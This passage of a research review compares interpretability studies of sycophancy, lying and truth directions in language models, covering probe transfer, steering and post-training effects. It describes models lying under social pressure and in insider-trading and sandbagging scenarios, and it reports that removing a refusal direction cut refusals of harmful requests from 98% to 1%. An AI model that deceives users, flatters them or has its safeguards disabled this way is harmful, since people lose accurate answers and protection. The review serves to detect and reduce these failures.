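| Dataset | True or honest | False or dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
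| Ethical | Correct verdict on whether an act is wrong | Incorrect verdict |
| Sycophantic | Model keeps its answer, which the user shares | Model switches to the user's answer |
| Expectation-inverted | False statement, when told to play a dishonest person | True statement, when told the same |
| Insider trading, sandbagging (underperforming on purpose), role-play | Honest replies in scenarios that encourage lying | Lies in the same scenarios |

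The sycophantic set is the most relevant here. The team first asked a multiple-choice question in science or mathematics and took the answer as the model's belief. They then asked again, adding a biography of an expert and that expert's answer. If the model changed its answer from A to D because a Stanford physicist answered D, the team counted that as a lie. In the matching honest case, the physicist and the model both answer A.

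The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement. The cases differ in whether the reply matches the model's earlier answer, so this tests honesty rather than truthfulness. The contrast is also relevant to the problem with the two directions that Vennemeyer and colleagues compared, sycophantic agreement (*a* − *t*) and genuine agreement (*a* + *t*), because it cancels *a* and leaves only *t*. If *t* were a general truth direction, a probe trained on ordinary facts should detect sycophantic lies fairly well.

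### Where the probes fail

In Llama-3.3-70B, the main model in the study, probes trained on the five truth types transferred poorly to sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, with an AUROC of only about 0.55. The probes were ordinary classifiers trained on the average activation over each reply. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 within its own dataset, and probes also transferred well among the truth types, with an AUROC of 0.99 from definitional to empirical statements, for example.

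These results fit poorly with both of the first two views. A probe trained on sycophantic lies detects them almost perfectly, so some trace of the model's original answer must survive the user's claim, contrary to a strong version of the updating view. But that trace looks little like the signal for an ordinary false statement, whereas the shared-circuit view would predict a resemblance. The user's answer conflicts with the model's earlier one in every sycophantic case and matches it in every honest case, so the probe may be detecting this conflict rather than dishonesty.

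The expectation-inverted set shows why failure to transfer is hard to interpret. Because the prompt asks for dishonesty, the team labels true statements as lies. A probe trained with these labels scored about 0.28 on the ordinary truth types, so it usually ranked false statements above true ones. The model's activations therefore still carried some information about literal truth, which the probe used in reverse.

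The sycophantic questions are also harder than statements about triangles. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that difficulty alone can stop a probe from transferring. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple statements about cities worked on negated and combined statements but did much worse when the model had to count. A probe trained on statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the model's activations did contain the information. Probes trained on one-step sums also did much worse on two-step sums.

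Ying and colleagues did not report a control that paired the same exam questions with right and wrong answers but involved no user, so part of the gap between facts and sycophancy could come from comparing easy statements with hard questions. The model's confidence is a less likely explanation. The model switched answers in only 8.5% of cases, mostly when it had been less sure, but the probes transferred just as poorly when the team kept only confident or correct initial answers.

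### Layers and instructions

Poulis and colleagues also found that truth directions depend on the layer and the prompt. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" classified nearly all true negated statements as false and nearly all false ones as true. This error disappeared in the middle layers. Experiments could therefore find two opposed truth directions in an early layer but only one in a later layer.

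The prompt had a similarly large effect. In early and middle layers, putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement about cities made the truth direction nearly perpendicular to the one for the bare statement. Different wordings of the instruction gave closely aligned directions, so the effect depended mostly on whether the model had to judge the statement at all.

Differences in instructions may explain part of the disagreement between Ying's team and Pandey, whose probes did transfer between sycophancy and factual judgement. In both of Pandey's tasks, the model judges a claim. In the spectrum study by Ying's team, the sycophantic task is to choose an option, and the factual statements are replies to "Please tell me a fact." Neither study varied the instruction, so this explanation is untested.

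### When a cosine predicts transfer

Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine between two probes explained 56% of the variation in how well they transferred. A modified version, the Mahalanobis cosine, explained 98%:

cos(A, B) = w_A · Σw_B / √((w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the probes' directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary along each dimension and how they vary together. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but if the activations have a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 1 along the second, the modified cosine is (100 − 1) / (100 + 1) = 0.98. The probes differ only in the sign of their weight on the second dimension, where the data hardly vary, so they give nearly the same scores.

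The improvement makes sense, but 98% is less impressive than it sounds. The formula is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A probe trained on the test domain is almost perfect there, so any other probe whose scores correlate with its scores must also do well. The measure summarises transfer well, but it doesn't explain why some domains share a direction. We also shouldn't expect it to predict the side effects of steering as well as it predicts transfer, because steering can push activations along dimensions in which they rarely vary.

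### Isolating general and specific directions

A single probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, including sycophantic lying. The team takes this as evidence for a general truth direction, but a probe can do well on every domain without detecting anything the domains share.

Suppose that true statements lie at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), while honest replies to users lie at (0, 1) and sycophantic ones at (0, −1). The direction that separates true from false is perpendicular to the one that separates honest from sycophantic. Their sum, (1, 1), still gives a score of +1 to every true or honest item and −1 to every false or sycophantic one, so it works as a general detector even though it only combines two specific directions.

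To separate general from specific directions, the researchers developed a procedure called Stratified INLP. It starts from iterative nullspace projection, which trains a probe, projects its direction out of every activation, and trains another on what remains. The procedure then works from the general to the specific:

1. Train on all domains together, and remove one direction after another. The first had an accuracy of 0.85 on logical statements and up to 1.00 on insider trading, and the next four also worked across domains.
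2. Repeat this for groups of domains, such as definitional, empirical and fictional statements, to remove what only those domains share.
3. Train on each domain separately. The directions that remain are accurate in their own domain and close to chance in most others.

The third step is good evidence that domain-specific information exists. The first step is weaker evidence for general directions, because each domain's signal may be spread over several dimensions, which could combine into five successful sums as easily as one.

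A second experiment looked for directions shared by some domains but not all. The team erased all linear information about one truth type, then trained new probes on the others. These probes still worked in their own domains, but they transferred to only some of the other domains they had transferred to before. When the team fitted a model of overlapping subspaces to the results, it assigned the most capacity to subspaces shared by three to six domains. The fit penalises total capacity, which favours shared subspaces because one of them can account for several results. This partly explains why domain-specific directions play a small role in the fitted model. But the same penalty should also favour a single subspace for all the domains, and the fit did not produce one.

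### Steering along each kind of direction

The researchers then steered Llama-3.1-8B to see which directions affect its answers. They used 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. The outcome was the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Steering along the domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increased the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. Steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07, which reduced those odds by about 7%. The domain-specific directions that were effective mostly made the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

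The effects were small, and they were smallest when the model initially preferred the wrong answer. Steering mainly strengthened or weakened preferences that were already correct. The test also favours specific directions, many of which came from factual data like the test questions. The team did not run the reverse experiment of steering sycophantic replies along each kind of direction.

Still, the result fits the idea that the general direction is a sum of specific ones. Part of that sum would come from sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy lowered factual accuracy even more than the general one did. A vector for honesty toward users may therefore fail to make a model more truthful about facts. The two goals may call for different directions, and here steering toward honesty slightly reduced factual accuracy.

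### Sycophantic lying before and after post-training

Ying and colleagues conclude that post-training makes models represent sycophantic lying less like other kinds of lying. In the base versions of Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, before post-training, probes trained on the truth types other than ethics detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The directions for sycophantic lying and for other falsehoods were also more similar in the base models. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

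Question difficulty is unlikely to explain the difference between base and chat models, since the questions come from the same source. But two Qwen models showed the difference only when the team used stronger regularisation, which keeps a probe's weights small. The evidence for the claim is therefore stronger for Llama than for language models in general.

"Sycophantic" may also mean something different in a base model. Post-training teaches a model that "I" in the user's message and "I" in its own reply refer to different speakers. A base model that reads an expert's biography followed by "I believe the answer is D" may give the same answer simply because it is continuing the text. Even if the geometry changes as claimed, the study doesn't show that the change causes sycophancy, since training that rewarded agreement could have produced both.

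### The truth direction stays and the refusal direction changes

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, seem to find the opposite. They computed a truth direction as the difference between mean activations on simple true and false statements, and found it highly similar in the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. On each of six datasets, a probe from the base Llama classified statements in the chat model with an accuracy within four percentage points of the chat model's own probe.

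The base model's direction also worked for steering the chat model. Du and colleagues measured how far each model's direction could move the chat model between answering "TRUE" and "FALSE", as a share of the largest possible change. Depending on the dataset, the share was 66% to 90% with the base model's direction and 62% to 88% with the chat model's own.

Refusal was different. It is the reverse of compliance, one of the usual stand-ins for helpfulness. The researchers took the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests. They then removed this direction while the chat version of Llama answered harmful requests, or added it while the model answered harmless ones:

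| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Chat model itself | 1% | 100% |
| Model with fine-tuning on sample answers only | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction barely worked in the chat model, possibly because the base model refused only 21% of harmful requests. Its direction may represent harmful topics with little connection to refusing. The change is less complete than it appears in the last row, since adding the base direction to the partly trained model raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 85%.

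The two studies measure different things, so their results don't conflict. Du and colleagues test whether the direction for factual truth stays the same when a base model becomes an assistant. Ying and colleagues measure how close the direction for sycophantic lying is to the directions for other falsehoods within each model. Suppose the factual direction is (1, 0) in both versions, while the sycophantic direction moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.2, 0.98). Du's measurement would show no change, but Ying's would show the cosine falling from 0.6 to 0.2. Du's statements involve no user or pressure, so they could not have revealed this change.

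Chen and colleagues offer a possible mechanism. They compared attention heads in the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, using a bare assertion such as "The answer is (B)" to avoid the problem with "I". The late heads that retrieve answers were almost unchanged. Nine of the ten strongest were the same in both versions, and the average effect was about 0.12 in each, on a scale where 1 means a head fully determines the change of answer. The early heads that carry a stated opinion also existed in the base model, but the ten strongest in the chat model had more than twice the effect they had in the base model (0.116 against 0.051).

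Post-training thus seems to have increased deference to a stated answer and left retrieval intact, at least in this model. A stronger opinion signal would redirect retrieval more completely, which might leave less of the ordinary error signal for a factual probe to detect. This would explain the results of all three studies, but nobody has tested whether redirecting retrieval more completely weakens the error signal.

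*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compares six base models with their post-trained versions and adds evidence that post-training changes how a model uses information. In every model, probes could distinguish true negated statements from false ones almost perfectly. Several base models still answered questions about such statements poorly, and post-training fixed their answers. The models also judged whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Probes again separated the two classes well and the models' answers did not, but here post-training made the answers less sensitive to the difference on average.

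Laubrock copied activations between versions of the same model to find where the repair for negated statements took place. From the middle layers onward, it took place in the tokens after the statement, where the model processes the question and prepares its answer. This also fits the contrast between the other two studies, since Du and colleagues computed their truth direction at the end of the statement, while Ying and colleagues read sycophancy from the reply. But in the lower layers, the statement's own representation also contributed to the repair, strongly in one of four models. None of Laubrock's tasks involved a user's opinion, so extending the result to sycophancy is an analogy.

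### Facts and opinions in two models

The overlap between giving in on facts and giving in on opinions also varies between models, as the cosines from Baez and colleagues suggest (0.84 in Gemma-3-12B and −0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B). The team also trained probes to detect when a model had given in, and tested each probe on the other kind of conversation:

| Training data → test data | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
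|---|---|---|
| Facts → facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts → opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions → opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions → facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

When a probe trained on one kind of conversation was tested on the other, its AUROC fell by 0.06 or 0.07 in Gemma and by 0.22 or 0.30 in Llama. A probe trained on both kinds did well on both in each model, much like the joint probe in the spectrum study.

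The wording of the replies could explain part of this. In Gemma, a classifier given only the text had an AUROC of 0.97 on facts and 0.91 on opinions, almost as high as the activation probes. In two examples from Gemma, the model gives in on a fact with "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" and on an opinion with "You're right to push back." A probe that detected this kind of phrase would transfer between facts and opinions even if giving in had a separate cause in each case. In Llama, the text-only scores were lower, at 0.88 and 0.84. Testing whether the text-only classifier also transfers between facts and opinions would show how much of the difference between the models is due to wording.

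*Gotta Catch them all* has a better control of this kind. A text-only classifier identified its three modes of sycophancy with only 57.8% accuracy, while the model's activations separated them perfectly from layer 14 onward. But perfect separation can reflect differences unrelated to sycophancy. In Baez's data, a probe distinguished factual from opinion sycophancy almost perfectly in both models, including Gemma, where the steering vectors nearly coincide. It did the same for replies that were not sycophantic, so it was probably detecting whether the conversation was about a fact or an opinion.

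The steering results in Gemma are harder to attribute to wording, because they concern what the model goes on to say. The opinion vector changed how often Gemma gave in on facts by up to 64 percentage points, compared with 68 for the fact vector. On opinions, the figures were 82 for the fact vector and 80 for the opinion vector. But before steering, Gemma gave in on 74% of facts and only 26% of opinions. Two behaviours can evidently share a direction and still occur at very different rates, so how often a model gives in on facts is a poor guide to how often it gives in on opinions.

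Pandey's result looks like the reverse of the Gemma result. In five models, agreeing with opinions used many of the same attention heads as judging facts, but the direction for this agreement was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual correctness, with cosines between −0.14 and 0.14. However, Pandey's factual direction separates true claims from false ones, a distinction that contested opinions don't have. In Baez's factual data the user is always wrong, and the direction separates giving in from holding firm, which a model can do on either kind of question. Opinions and facts could therefore share a direction for giving in without sharing one for truth.

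### One vector or two

Since the two directions differ in Llama, Baez and colleagues tried steering along both at once, and compared this with steering along a single vector computed from both kinds of example. With *f* as the fact vector and *o* as the opinion vector, the two-vector method is

new h = h + αf + βo

They tried many strengths and excluded those at which too many replies became incoherent or unclear. The lowest rates of giving in were:

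| Method | Facts | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| One combined vector | 11% | 14% |
| Two separate vectors | 9% | 7% |

The improvement on opinions is large enough to be interesting, but the comparison favours two vectors. The combined vector should lie close to an average of the other two, so the pair can reproduce almost all of its effects with α and β roughly equal. There are also many more settings to try with the pair, and the lowest of many noisy results tends to be lower than the lowest of a few. On facts, the gain of two points is about two conversations in a test set of 100, although the team averaged over five runs. It would be fairer to choose the strengths on one set of conversations and measure the result on another, using the same setting for facts and opinions, since the best setting for one may not be the best for the other.

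### What two models can show

If the steering results hold up, giving in on facts and giving in on opinions are not fully separate in Gemma-3-12B, but they don't share a single mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B either. Neither full separation nor a shared mechanism would then hold for this pair of behaviours in every model.

Two models are too few to show which pattern is more common. Even if they were a random sample of language models, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share that resemble Gemma would run from about 1% to 99%. Comparing them also can't show what causes the difference, because they come from different companies, differ in size and training data, and responded best to steering at different layers. Any of these factors could matter, and so could the wording of the models' replies.

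The evidence that post-training matters is also narrower than it looks from the number of studies. Ying, Du, Chen and Baez all used Llama-3.1-8B, so their results partly describe the same model. Repeating Baez's experiment on the base and chat versions of both Llama and Gemma would be more informative than adding a third chat model. If facts and opinions shared a direction in both base models but only in Gemma's chat version, post-training would be the likely cause of the difference. If the base models already differed, the cause would have to be their architecture or original training.

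## Whether steering can reduce sycophancy and leave true agreement intact

On the shared view, but not the separate view, steering against sycophancy must also weaken agreement with users who are right. Testing whether steering can reduce sycophancy alone is therefore a more direct way to decide between the two views than comparing directions. The test requires measuring how often the steered model still agrees with users who are right, which steering studies often don't do.

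### Asking about both sides

Buchan built a test around that measurement and called it dual-stance evaluation. For each topic, the user states one view in some conversations and the opposite in others, such as that the Earth is flat or that it is round. Llama-3-8B had to play a friend in a casual chat and say whether it agreed. The main test covered 25 topics, from matters of taste to settled facts, with 20 sampled answers to each of the 50 statements.

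Asking about both sides of a question helps to identify sycophancy when there is no right answer. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies but only 16% of the time with the reverse, which suggests a preference for books rather than sycophancy. But it agreed 100% of the time that cats are better pets than dogs and 95% of the time with the reverse. Buchan counted a topic as sycophantic if the model agreed with each side more than 60% of the time. Of the seven topics that qualified, six were matters of taste and the seventh was whether sugar is as addictive as hard drugs.

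The steering vector was the average activation when the model disagreed minus the average when it agreed, taken at layer 8 of 32. Adding it should make the model agree less, and Buchan set out three hypotheses about how:

- **The vector is specific to sycophancy.** Agreement falls on sycophantic topics, and agreement with true statements stays the same.
- **The vector is a general push toward "no".** Agreement falls equally on both.
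- **The vector is general, but some agreement resists it.** Agreement falls on both, by different amounts.

The results favoured the third. Agreement fell by 88.9% on sycophantic items and by 14.3% on true factual statements, from similar baselines of 93.2% and 95.7%. In a smaller check with a random vector, the two drops differed by 7.3 points, compared with 74.6 for the steering vector. The steered model was less likely to agree that the Earth is round or that the Moon landing was real. An evaluation that used only false statements would have missed this, because the model agreed with them less than 6% of the time even before steering.

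The 14.3% figure slightly understates the drop in agreement. The baseline of 95.7% matches the average for five of the six facts, excluding the statement that humans and dinosaurs did not live at the same time, which the model accepted only 55% of the time. Across all six facts, agreement fell by 20%.

The two groups also contain different kinds of claims. Nearly all the sycophantic items are opinions, because the model already rejected the false facts, while all the items they are compared with are facts. In the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, Baez and colleagues found that a vector for giving in on opinions changed how often the model gave in on facts by at most 11 points, half the effect of the vector built from facts. Some of the gap in the dual-stance results could therefore come from the difference between opinions and facts rather than from sycophancy.

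### How firmly the model held each view

Even with similar baselines, the model may have held one kind of view more firmly than the other. In 20 samples, a model that agrees with probability 99.9% looks much like one that agrees with probability 95%, but it is far harder to shift. Suppose steering lowers the log-odds of agreement by 5 on every item. Agreement then falls from 95% to 11%, but from 99.9% to only 87%. So a uniform push toward "no" could produce much of the pattern that Buchan takes as evidence against such a push.

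A general push against agreement probably can't produce the whole effect. The model agreed only 83% of the time that vaccines do not cause autism, and the same push would cut that to about 3%. That drop alone would lower the average for the five facts by 16 points, more than the whole fall observed. This is only a rough check, because there were so few answers per statement.

Firmness does seem to affect steering in other settings. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steered three models toward "unknown" while they answered questions about obscure facts. When a model's wrong answer varied from sample to sample, steering raised the rate at which it declined to answer by 18 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model. When the model repeated the same wrong answer, the rate rose by only 2 to 5 points.

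Buchan found that steering's effect on a topic could be predicted from how often the model agreed with each of two opposing claims. The lower of the two rates correlated with the size of the change at 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on 12 new ones. Buchan acknowledges that this rate may indicate how shallow the model's agreement is. The prediction was far off for zoos, which the model usually agreed were unethical and also usually agreed were ethical. The predicted fall was 72%, but the actual fall was 24%.

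The prompt mattered even more than the topic. Buchan repeated the test at half the steering strength on three sycophantic topics and three facts, with two further prompts, one neutral and one casting the model as an expert:

| Prompt | Agreement on sycophantic topics, before → after | Agreement with true facts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Casual friend | 93% → 41% | 100% → 97% |
| Neutral | 5% → 0% | 100% → 70% |
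| Expert | 2% → 2% | 100% → 93% |

Without the instruction to act like a friend, there was almost no sycophancy to remove. With it, the model may have been playing a role, since friends tend to have opinions on cats and dogs. Yet steering's side effect on factual agreement was largest with the neutral prompt. Buchan suggests that the friendly context partly protects this agreement. Each percentage for the facts is based on only about 30 answers, but the contrast is a good reason not to assume that side effects measured with one prompt will be the same with another.

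### Two subspaces and one steering vector

Buchan next asked whether the model represents the two kinds of agreement differently before it answers. The data were 149 activations from sycophantic agreement and 54 from factual agreement, both at layer 8. For each group, principal component analysis gave the ten axes along which the activations vary most. The similarity of the two resulting subspaces is

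similarity = (cos² θ₁ + cos² θ₂ + … + cos² θ₁₀) / 10

where the θs are the angles between matched pairs of axes. Identical subspaces score 1 and perpendicular ones 0. The two kinds of agreement scored 0.153, while random splits of the same activations averaged 0.317. One pair of axes was only 24 degrees apart and accounts for more than half of the 0.153. Most of the others were close to perpendicular.

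About 31% of the steering vector's squared length falls in the sycophantic subspace and 33% in the factual one, a ratio of 0.94. The vector therefore doesn't lie mainly in the sycophantic subspace, which would have explained its larger effect on sycophancy.

A vector can project equally onto two different subspaces. For example, if sycophantic agreement varies along the first and second of three axes, and factual agreement along the first and third, the subspaces differ but a vector along the first axis lies in both. The subspaces measured here may overlap in a similar way, since they have one closely aligned pair of directions.

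Buchan concludes that a distinction can be readable from activations without being controllable through them. Both halves of that conclusion need some qualification here. The real split puts cats on one side and vaccines on the other, while the random splits mix topics, so both appear in each group. Any two sets of unrelated topics might look as distinct as the real split, so assigning whole topics to groups at random would be a fairer comparison. The test of control used a vector that contrasts all agreement with all disagreement, so nothing in its construction would make it favour one kind of agreement. A vector built to separate the two kinds might still be selective.

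Buchan offers two explanations for the gap. The distinction between sycophancy and true agreement may be represented in a few attention heads and diluted in the residual stream. If so, steering those heads should reduce sycophancy and leave true agreement intact. Or the distinction may emerge only as the model writes its answer, and then steering heads at a single layer should fail too. Genadi and colleagues steered attention heads in a Llama model and halved how often it yielded to users' objections, while corrections stayed about as common as before. This fits the first explanation better, but the users in their tests only objected and never stated a correct claim for the model to accept.

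### Why a good detector can be a poor control

There is also a mathematical reason to expect reading and controlling to come apart. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions from a family that runs from the best detector to the plain difference in means:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ, rescaled to length 1

Here Δμ is the difference in means, Σ is the covariance of activations within each class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, w points in nearly the same direction as Δμ. As λ shrinks, w gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot within a class.

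Suppose the means of two classes differ by 1 along each of two axes, and examples within a class have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The difference in means, (1, 1), is a poor detector because the first axis is so noisy. If the data are normally distributed, its AUROC is about 0.56. The best detector, (0.01, 1), almost ignores the first axis and reaches 0.76. But if the model's behaviour depends on the first axis, steering along (0.01, 1) will hardly change that behaviour.

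Sadeghi and Becker tested this for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. For a fair comparison, they adjusted the steering strength for each direction so that all directions changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer, the best steering direction was closer to the difference in means than the best detector was.

A signal can also be hard to steer with because it overlaps with what the model needs for its task. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe identified these failures with 71.6% accuracy, against 66.7% for always guessing the more common class. None of 29 steering set-ups improved the model's answers. About 88% of the failure direction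 coincided with a general direction for right and wrong answers, and steering along that shared part cut accuracy by 12.1 points. The probe was weak, so the failure of steering is less surprising. The overlap would still be a problem for reducing sycophancy if resisting a user and judging a claim rely on the same signal.

Steering can also work where decoding fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as naming a country's capital. In a Llama base model, the vector for capitals produced the right answer 88% of the time, but the logit lens recovered that answer less than 6% of the time. A trained probe might have found more, since the logit lens can only detect answers.

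### A direction that failed on new questions

Researchers need to confirm that they can read a direction in a model before asking whether it can control the model. Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a "capitulation direction" in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. After each answer to a trivia question, the user objected by expressing simple doubt, claiming expertise, appealing to emotion, or reporting that everyone else disagreed. The models replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 42% and 43% of conversations.

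The accuracy of these numbers depends on the grading method. A program that searches each reply for the correct answer will mark "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" as correct when the answer is Mars. Grading with another language model instead raised the measured rate of yielding by 18 points in Qwen and 24 in Llama.

The search itself had several safeguards:

1. **Compare conversations about the same question.** The team subtracted the average activation when the model held firm from the average when it gave in, separately for each question, then averaged the differences. A direction that only tracked the topic would cancel out.
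2. **Test on questions left out of the calculation.** The four conversations about a question share most of their text, so the team left out all four together.
3. **Shuffle the labels.** Repeating the procedure 20 times with meaningless labels shows what AUROC the method can produce by chance.
4. **Look for something that must be there.** The same procedure had to detect whether the user had objected at all.
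5. **Set the pass mark in advance.** The AUROC had to reach 0.70 and exceed the shuffled average by two standard deviations.

| AUROC | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| On the questions used to build the direction | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| On questions left out | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Two standard deviations above shuffled labels | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Whether the user objected, on questions left out | 1.00 | 1.00 |

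Both models failed. Qwen narrowly beat the shuffled labels but fell far short of 0.70, and Llama neither beat the shuffled labels nor reached 0.70. A less careful study could have reported success with Llama based on the first row. As the Qwen sample grew from 52 conversations to 355, the AUROC on the questions used to build the direction fell from 0.79 to 0.62, as happens when a method fits noise.

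This rules out a strong, single capitulation direction at the last token before the reply, at least in these two models with this method. The first safeguard, which uses each question once with each kind of objection, also largely cancels out any signal of how sure the model was of its answer, because comparisons within a question are always between different objections. But a version without this matching did little better, at 0.56 and 0.58.

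Pooling the four objections may also have masked differences in how they work, since simple doubt was the most effective objection for Qwen and the emotional appeal was the most effective for Llama.

In larger models, activations contain modest information about whether the model will yield. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) used a model's state before the user objected to predict whether it would abandon a correct answer. The model's confidence alone gave an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80. Adding a probe raised this to between 0.80 and 0.84 in three of four tests, on Qwen3-4B and OLMo-2-7B, with no gain in the fourth. The probe alone never clearly beat confidence.

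Aamir and Bin Adil had decided to try steering only if the direction passed their test, and it failed, so they never tried. Their result is therefore only about reading the direction. Function vectors show that a direction can sometimes steer a model even when a standard method of reading it fails.

### Genuine agreement among the honest examples

One way to build a more selective direction is to include agreement with correct users among the honest examples. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) did this for Llama-3.1-8B, using statements and replies from Vennemeyer and colleagues. A reply counted as sycophantic if it accepted a professor's false claim and as honest if it stated the truth. Agreement with correct users made up 29% of the honest replies.

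Their best probe, a difference in means at the last token, had an AUROC of 0.976 on new examples from the training subjects and 0.879 on arithmetic, which was not in the training data. Bajwa and Poesio warn that these scores could partly reflect an ability to detect agreement, and they did not test sycophantic against genuine agreement separately. But their figures do set a minimum. The overall score is a weighted average of two comparisons:

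AUROC = 0.71 × (sycophantic vs candid disagreement) + 0.29 × (sycophantic vs genuine agreement)

A probe that detected only agreement would score 1 on the first comparison and 0.5 on the second, or 0.855 overall. The probe scored 0.976, which requires at least 0.92 on the second comparison, so it had learned more than agreement. Its score of 0.879 on arithmetic requires only 0.58 on the second comparison, so it may have relied mostly on agreement when the subject changed. These calculations assume that the test sets had the same share of genuine agreement as the training set.

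Steering was much less successful than detection. The probe read layer 19, but Bajwa and Poesio steered layers 6 to 10 because pushes there had the largest effect on a separate measure, in which the model judges whether the assistant in a transcript was sycophantic. They then had the model write its own replies, and another model scored these from 1 to 10. These are the results for difference in means on the training subjects:

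| Steering strength | Sycophancy | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 8.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| 1 | 9.7 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At half strength, steering had no effect. At full strength, the model accepted nearly every false claim but wrote barely coherent text, and at double strength it produced nonsense. The two other directions left the replies almost unchanged. The total shift was probably too large. Full strength moves the activation by the whole gap between sycophantic and candid replies at each of five consecutive layers, and these shifts add up in the residual stream.

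The two measures also gave conflicting results. The replies were most sycophantic at full strength, yet steering at that strength made the model less likely to judge a transcript sycophantic. A direction can evidently change how a model classifies sycophancy without changing its behavior to match, so the classification measure was a poor guide to where to steer.

Bajwa and Poesio only tried to induce sycophancy in a model that was answering candidly. They did not try to reduce it or measure whether genuine agreement survived. Their results show that a direction can be useful for detecting sycophancy but work poorly for steering it. They do not show whether steering can reduce sycophancy without also reducing genuine agreement.

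### Corrections lost along with yielding

Lee tried to reduce a form of sycophancy and measured what else changed. The test used reconsidering an answer as a stand-in for agreement. When the user says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the model may abandon a right answer or correct a wrong one. The steering vector was the average activation when the model kept a right answer minus the average when it abandoned one.

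In Qwen3-4B, adding this vector at layer 18 cut the share of right answers that the model abandoned from 6.1% to zero. But the share of wrong answers that it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, so the model changed its answers less often without becoming more accurate. Removing the part of the vector shared with the matching direction for wrong answers led to the same trade-off. In Qwen3-8B the vector had little effect, and in OLMo-2-7B it did no better than a random vector.

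Lee also tried steering only when a probe predicted that the first answer was right. This improved Qwen3-4B's accuracy by at most 0.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when the right answers were known in advance. The probe had an AUROC of 0.81, which is good for a detector, but it made too many errors to be useful here.

The Qwen models had to answer without reasoning in these experiments, which may be why the two behaviours moved together. Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers after the challenge when it was allowed 96 tokens for its reply. With 1,024 tokens it corrected 43%, while the share of right answers it abandoned rose only from 8% to 14%. A probe trained to predict corrections also helped predict yielding when replies were short, but not when they were long. The two behaviours might therefore be easier to steer separately when the model has room to reason, though Lee did not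 test this.

Lee first measured the link between the two behaviours as a cosine of 0.785, but withdrew the measurement because shuffled labels gave values between 0.6 and 0.9. This is another reason to be cautious about the cosines between pressure and evidence in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. Orthogonalised steering in that paper brought only modest gains, which varied by model.

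### Why one study found a clean separation

Vennemeyer and colleagues found that steering sycophantic agreement barely affected genuine agreement. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this:

| Study | Direction built from | Layers steered | Aim of steering | Effect on true agreement or corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | Sycophantic agreement vs other replies | Effects from about layer 20 in Qwen3-30B | Mostly to increase sycophancy | Small |
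| Buchan | All disagreement vs all agreement | 8 of 32 | To reduce it | Agreement with facts fell by 14% to 20% |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Sycophantic vs candid replies | 6–10 of 32 | To increase it | Not measured |
| Lee | Right answers kept vs abandoned | 18 in Qwen3-4B | To reduce yielding | Most corrections lost |

The most important difference is probably how the two studies construct the direction. A vector against sycophantic agreement pushes the model away from agreement and toward truth, and these effects partly cancel when the user is right. Buchan's vector lacks the push toward truth. It may even push away from truth, because on factual topics the model disagreed almost only with false statements, so the vector could partly represent "this claim is false". Adding it to a conversation about a round Earth would then make the model represent a true claim more like a false one. If this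 explanation is right, the two studies don't conflict.

The choice of layer may also matter. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that sycophantic and true agreement have nearly the same direction in early layers, which is where Buchan steered, as did Bajwa and Poesio. But Buchan's steering was just as unselective at layer 16 and had almost no effect at layer 24, so moving to a later layer would not have been enough.

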